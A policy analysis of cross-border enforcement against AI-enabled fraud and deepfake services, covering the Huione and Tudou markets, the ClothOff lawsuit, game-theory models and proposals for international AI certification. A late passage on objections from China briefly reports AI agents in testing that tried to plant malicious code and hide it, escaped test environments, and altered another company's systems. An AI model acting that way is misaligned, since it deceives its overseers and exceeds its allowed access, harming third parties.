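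Huione Guarantee was a Cambodian-linked marketplace on Telegram where scammers bought stolen data, money laundering and other services. "Guarantee" markets hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers, which lets criminals trade with strangers. The payments for Haotian AI showed that sellers of AI tools are part of this economy too.

Telegram banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels and usernames, and the market disappeared on 13 May 2025. Its merchants moved at once to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, according to Elliptic data reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Payments to Huione fell almost to zero. Within six weeks, Tudou had more than doubled its users and was taking in as much money as Huione had before the ban. Huione's owners had prepared for this by buying 30% of Tudou in December 2024.

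This is some of the clearest evidence of displacement in any of the cases, because Elliptic could measure both markets before and after the ban. Nearly all the trade, by value, seems to have moved. However, the figures measure payments to the markets, not scam victims' losses.

In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the United States says was a front for one of Asia's largest criminal organisations. American prosecutors also charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cambodia* (2025). Chen was not in custody until 6 January 2026, when Cambodia arrested him after a months-long joint investigation with China and sent him there at Beijing's request. Cambodia had also revoked his citizenship, according to Reuters' *Cambodia arrests, extradites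 alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China* (2026).

Two days later Cambodia's central bank put Prince Bank, a subsidiary, into liquidation (Seoung, 2026, *Cambodia*). In April Cambodia also sent Li Xiong, a former chairman of the Huione Group, to China. Chinese state media called him a core member of Chen's gang. The Cambodian government hoped to close every online scam centre by the end of that month (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Cambodia*).

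Chen's transfer shows that a government can get a suspect quickly if it has enough influence over the country where he lives. The arrest came 12 weeks after the American indictment became public. But Chen was sent to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. American investigators may never question him, and victims outside China may learn little from a trial there.

Tudou began to wind down in the same month, after handling about $12 billion in total. Elliptic linked the closure to Chen's arrest and the sanctions on the Prince Group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. Cambodian police had also stepped up their raids on scam compounds in late 2025, so it is unclear how much each measure contributed.

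The trade moved again. *The Tudou Succession*, by the security company Flare, found that three groups claimed to have taken over Tudou, while much of its real business went to an existing market called Xinbi. Elliptic's Tom Robinson says in The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) that Xinbi had recovered and grown after Telegram's earlier action against it. He adds that Telegram stopped acting against these markets after it closed Huione's market, so merchants had no need to leave Telegram.

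The measures against Huione's payment business also had a limited effect at first. Crypto News Australia's *Dark Markets Shift to Tudou After $27B Huione Shutdown, Elliptic Finds* reports that Huione Pay was still processing large sums in June 2025, after the US Treasury had labelled its parent company a money-laundering concern. Sanctions, arrests and closures removed a bank, two marketplaces and two alleged leaders within a year. They may have made scamming riskier and more expensive, but scammers could still buy what they needed.

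### The ClothOff case

ClothOff is a service that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued it in federal court. She says a classmate used it in 2023 on an Instagram photo of her at the beach. A clinic at Yale Law School filed the case for her. She is asking the court to order the owners to delete all the images and shut down the service.

The complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, Belarus, according to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that the defendants have been hard to locate, and that the lawyers believe a brother and sister run the service, possibly as part of a larger network. No court has confirmed these claims about ownership.

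Police would face similar obstacles. They could deal with the classmate at home, ask American companies to preserve records, and ask the British Virgin Islands who controls the company, though the answer might be another shell company. Dual criminality might be easier to establish than in a case about an adult, because the victim was a minor and most countries ban sexual images of children. A request to Belarus for evidence would probably stall. Belarus has signed the UN Convention, but the treaty is not in force and the United States has not signed it, so American prosecutors could not use it to require Belarusian help. An arrest would depend almost entirely on the Belarusian government.

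| Action | Needs help from Belarus? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the two major app stores | No | The app is no longer in those stores |
| Bans by most social media platforms | No | Fewer places to find and promote it |
| San Francisco's lawsuit against 16 such websites | Probably, to stop the operators themselves | ClothOff kept operating |
| New Jersey lawsuit | Probably, for the same reason | Trouble finding the defendants |

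Only the private companies' actions are known to have reduced ClothOff's reach. They closed off the easiest ways for a teenager to come across it, though it is unclear how many users the app lost. After more than two years of complaints, anyone could still use it on the web or through a Telegram bot. Its operators planned to grow, and internal plans obtained by Der Spiegel included marketing campaigns for Britain, France and Spain, according to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*.

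The lawsuits could still become useful without Belarus's cooperation. If the defendants never appear, the court can issue a default judgment, which the student's lawyers could take to web hosts, registrars and payment companies. Telegram is the obvious gap, since it could remove the bot without any foreign government's permission.

A Dutch case, also about sexual images made without consent, went much better for the complainants because the operator was a known company with a public address, paying customers and a business to protect. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, went to court over the fake nudes that xAI's Grok could make, and on 26 March 2026 the court granted all its claims.

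### Is existing criminal law enough?

Anjum and Abdalla argue that using AI does not automatically turn an act into a new kind of crime. A scam is still fraud, for example, if a chatbot writes the messages. They want governments to show what existing laws fail to cover before adding offences. Britain has proposed a similar test for the UN protocol: first whether the convention is insufficient, then whether other international agreements leave a real gap.

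This view is convincing for hacking and fraud. American prosecutors could charge Chen under ordinary fraud and money-laundering laws, and a new AI offence would not have brought him to New York. It is less convincing for fake nudes of adults and for people who knowingly sell AI tools for fraud, because the UN Convention's wording may not cover either.

Critics of the existing system are usually more concerned about speed. An operator who loses a website can copy the software to another server within days, while a request for evidence may take months. A simple calculation shows why this matters:

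share of time offline = days to rebuild ÷ (days to rebuild + days until the next takedown)

If an operator needs three days to rebuild a site and the authorities need 60 days to close each new version, the service is offline about 5% of the time (3 ÷ 63). If a registrar or platform instead removes each copy after three days, the service is offline 50% of the time. A tougher sentence would not change either number unless it deterred the operator from rebuilding.

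Adding offences to a treaty would do little to shorten this delay. Courts could help more by issuing orders that cover later copies of the same service, so victims do not need a new case for every web address. Such orders need a quick appeal process, because a mistaken one could close a lawful business before the court hears from its owner.

Marketplaces and large scam businesses are also harder to rebuild than software is to copy. A marketplace needs merchants who trust it with their money, and a large scam business needs buildings, workers and a way to launder its income. Tudou could replace Huione quickly because it was already running and Huione's owners had already bought a stake in it. Prince Bank would be much harder to replace. Fast removals therefore suit services such as ClothOff, which depend on casual users finding them, while sanctions and arrests, which take longer, are better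 aimed at the people and banks behind the large scam networks.

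## Getting other countries to adopt common rules

Cambodia handed Chen Zhi over when China asked, but a government under no such pressure may see little reason to pursue people whose victims live elsewhere. Lax rules can bring it investment, rent, taxes and sometimes bribes, while enforcing strict ones means paying inspectors and prosecutors whose work would mainly protect foreigners.

### Why a state may prefer lax rules

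Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how governments and companies compete over such rules in *AI regulation* (2025). Within one country, the model has three steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If companies evade, the government decides whether to enforce harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or to tolerate the evasion.

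A company that finds a country's rules too costly can leave that market. Each government's choice also affects the others, because countries compete for AI companies and companies play governments off against one another. Countries might keep different rules and accept some regulatory arbitrage, or agree on common ones. A large market's rules might also spread abroad, as the EU hopes its AI Act will. Lancieri and colleagues think the most likely result is fragmentation, with some cooperation within groups of allied countries.

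The model applies better to AI developers than to offenders. A developer may comply to keep its customers, but a scam compound has no lawful market to lose. The model also assumes that a government regulates to protect its own citizens. If the victims live abroad, the government may never get past the first step.

A simple game with invented numbers shows the problem. Two similar states each choose strict or lax rules. A state that chooses lax rules gains 3 points but loses 1 through crime at home, and its neighbour loses 4. In each cell below, the first number is state A's result and the second is state B's.

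| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A and B are each 2 points better off with lax rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose lax rules and end at −2, although both would have had 0 under strict ones. The 4 points of harm that each causes abroad do not affect its choice, because the other state bears them.

Now suppose that a lax state loses access to foreign markets worth 3. If its neighbour is strict, laxity brings it −1 (3 − 1 − 3) instead of 2, and strict rules still bring it 0. If its neighbour is lax, the figures are −5 and −4. Strict rules are now better by 1 point in both cases. More generally, a state will choose strict rules if:

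probability of losing access × value of access > gain from laxity − its own cost from laxity

The right-hand side is 2 in this example, so the threat works only if the state thinks other countries are more than two-thirds likely to carry it out. At 60%, the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than 2, so the state stays lax.

The neighbour could also pay the other state to adopt strict rules. The neighbour loses 4 from the other state's laxity, so any payment between 2 and 4 would leave both better off. But if the harm falls on fifty countries instead of one, each may wait for the others to pay.

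Nobody has measured these values for a real country, and governments may misjudge them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the great powers overestimate what they gain by dropping safety rules to stay ahead of rivals. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained this way may not last. If the true gain were below 1 point in the game, lax rules would leave a country worse off even without a penalty. But a lead of a few months can still be valuable, since defenders have about that long before open models catch up. The argument also hardly applies to a state that tolerates scam compounds for the money.

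### Four ways to change the choice

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes creating an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries as having adequate rules. Public listing, shared testing and technical help could be used with or without certification.

| Design | Who decides | Who verifies | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
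| Certification with trade limits | The organisation's board sets standards; member states restrict trade | National regulators check companies; the organisation checks the regulators | Adds a loss of market access |
| Public listing | Member governments | Assessors from other countries | Adds a loss of reputation and business |
| Shared testing | The governments taking part, plus the developer if the model is closed | Each institute can repeat the others' tests | No direct effect, but supplies evidence |
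| Technical help | The state that asks for it and the donors | The organisation's inspectors | Makes strict rules cheaper |

#### Certification with trade limits

One version of the proposal would require a country to license three groups before it could earn a certificate: developers of models above a computing threshold, such as 10^24 operations; companies that use large amounts of computing for training; and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed AI companies and would have to report customers who used frontier models for high-risk purposes. The EU AI Act largely does not put duties on such hosts.

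Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified states could lose its own certificate. Most agreements rely on somebody finding the political will to punish a violator. Here punishment would be the default, and a government would need political will to avoid it, which makes the threat more credible. In the game, the credibility of the threat matters as much as its size.

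The scheme could fail if a few large markets left, because others might then follow. It would also be hard to apply at a border, since customs officers cannot see which model helped design a product.

The threshold would miss many of the models that offenders use. CopyCop, for example, seems to have modified the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training that version took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations (6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12), just under 10^24.

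Verifying compliance is also difficult, because international inspectors who examined leading companies directly might learn their technical secrets and pass them on. Trager and colleagues therefore propose leaving these inspections to national regulators, but a government that profits from lax rules may not inspect its own companies honestly.

#### Public listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Its assessors look at 11 practical outcomes as well as a country's laws. Being listed hurts a country because banks treat business with it as riskier.

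A list of countries with weak AI governance would need companies to respond to it in the same way. Cloud providers, payment companies and model developers could check customers from listed countries more closely. If they ignored the list, it would be little more than a public warning.

Listing can also fail when a government has little left to lose or does not control its territory. FATF put Myanmar on its black list in October 2022, and scam compounds were still operating there years later. Member governments might also keep their allies, or themselves, off the list. A useful list would grade each country separately on developers' duties, distribution, hosting and enforcement, because a single grade would hide the differences between them. The United States, for example, prosecutes hackers and fraudsters, but American repositories carry thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

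#### Shared testing

National AI institutes already run some tests together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and the two institutes later tested Kimi K3. Joint tests need no treaty, and a government may trust a result more if its own staff helped produce it.

An institute that tests AI models and finds a dangerous ability usually cannot stop the release. Testers also need the developer's permission to examine a closed model before release, and many countries have no institute to take part in shared testing. Such testing would have more effect if other measures used the results, for example if a failed test counted against a country's certificate.

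#### Technical help

Some states have lax rules because they cannot afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues propose letting these states ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, though each state would still be responsible for penalties. There is a precedent in aviation. After an international audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, which helped resolve a significant safety concern.

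Suppose that half of the 3 points a state gains from laxity is money saved by not having a regulator. If donors fund a regulator, the gain falls to 1.5, and the state is still 0.5 points better off being lax. This funding alone would not change the state's choice, but it would lower the expected loss needed to change it from just over 2 points to just over 0.5.

Kyrgyzstan also had its own reason to want safe aircraft, because its citizens fly on them. Training is less likely to work where the victims are foreigners and local officials share the profits. A government in that position could accept the money and inspectors, then never impose a penalty.

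### What Moonshot did voluntarily

Developers can also act without an agreement between governments. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
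|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot gave up some hacking ability but kept the model competitive: it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

The effect on offenders is probably small. Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3. Someone who switches from Kimi K3 to the new model goes from failing two tasks in three to failing about one in five. Anyone who wants a slightly more capable model can download DeepSeek's instead. Moonshot faces the same problem as a strict state in the game, because restraint puts it at a disadvantage while a less careful rival can supply the offenders. A common rule on training data could have covered both companies.

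Moonshot's decision may not have been entirely voluntary. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to look responsible. If fear of losing chips or customers influenced the decision, that would modestly support the idea that outside pressure can change a developer's choices.

### Where the talks stand

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could learn the same things about the United States, so both sides may be reluctant to reveal much.

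In September the United States and China formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to both sides' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In early December it was unclear whether it had taken place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

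President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, but reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

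None of this commits either country to rules on criminal misuse, though cooperation against ordinary crime has gone further. Xi said joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could expand. MacCarthy points to existing cooperation against scam centres and child abuse networks, and thinks joint work on AI could last if it stays narrow and technical. A shared procedure for shutting down scam software would meet those conditions better than a general treaty on AI.

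Rivalry still limits what the two sides will agree to. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Common rules through the United Nations are further away. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make binding rules. The proposed protocol to the UN cybercrime convention could add binding AI offences, but governments have only begun to discuss it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Without the United States, a certification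 scheme would lack one of the markets that would make exclusion costly.

### Objections from China and poorer countries

One complaint from China is that Washington treats Chinese open models as the danger even though American models also cause harm. Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, makes this argument in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. Wei's example is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models carried out the attack and GLM-5.2 helped the defenders. Wei concludes that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries need to cooperate on governing AI.

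MacCarthy describes other incidents involving closed American models. During a British test, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

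These were accidents in testing, so they are weak evidence about malicious use. Cases of deliberate misuse, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude and the scam software that ran on GPT-4, support the complaint better. A scheme aimed only at Chinese models would have missed both. The natural response is to hold American developers, hosts and resellers to the same standard, but the US government would then have to accept foreign scrutiny of American companies.

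Poorer countries have a different reason to object. Large companies can afford licensing more easily, and a country that failed certification could lose the chips it needs to build its own industry. Lancieri and colleagues also warn that companies may shape the rules to serve their own interests, and think American technology companies and France's Mistral have already done so to some extent. Trager and colleagues discuss reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade those countries to join, but would also give the leading companies' home governments more power over other countries' rules.

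Trager and colleagues reply that poorer countries also need protection from AI's harms, and could join cheaply if the organisation monitored companies for them. They propose giving these countries seats on the board and sharing safe AI technology with them. Poorer countries have an interest in common rules against fraud because scam networks defraud and traffic their citizens too.

The reply is less convincing on access to technology, because the proposal backs its safety standards with trade restrictions but has no comparable penalty for rich countries that fail to share technology. One remedy would be to delay trade restrictions against a poorer country until it had received the promised help and had time to use it. Rich countries with lax rules would not need this delay.
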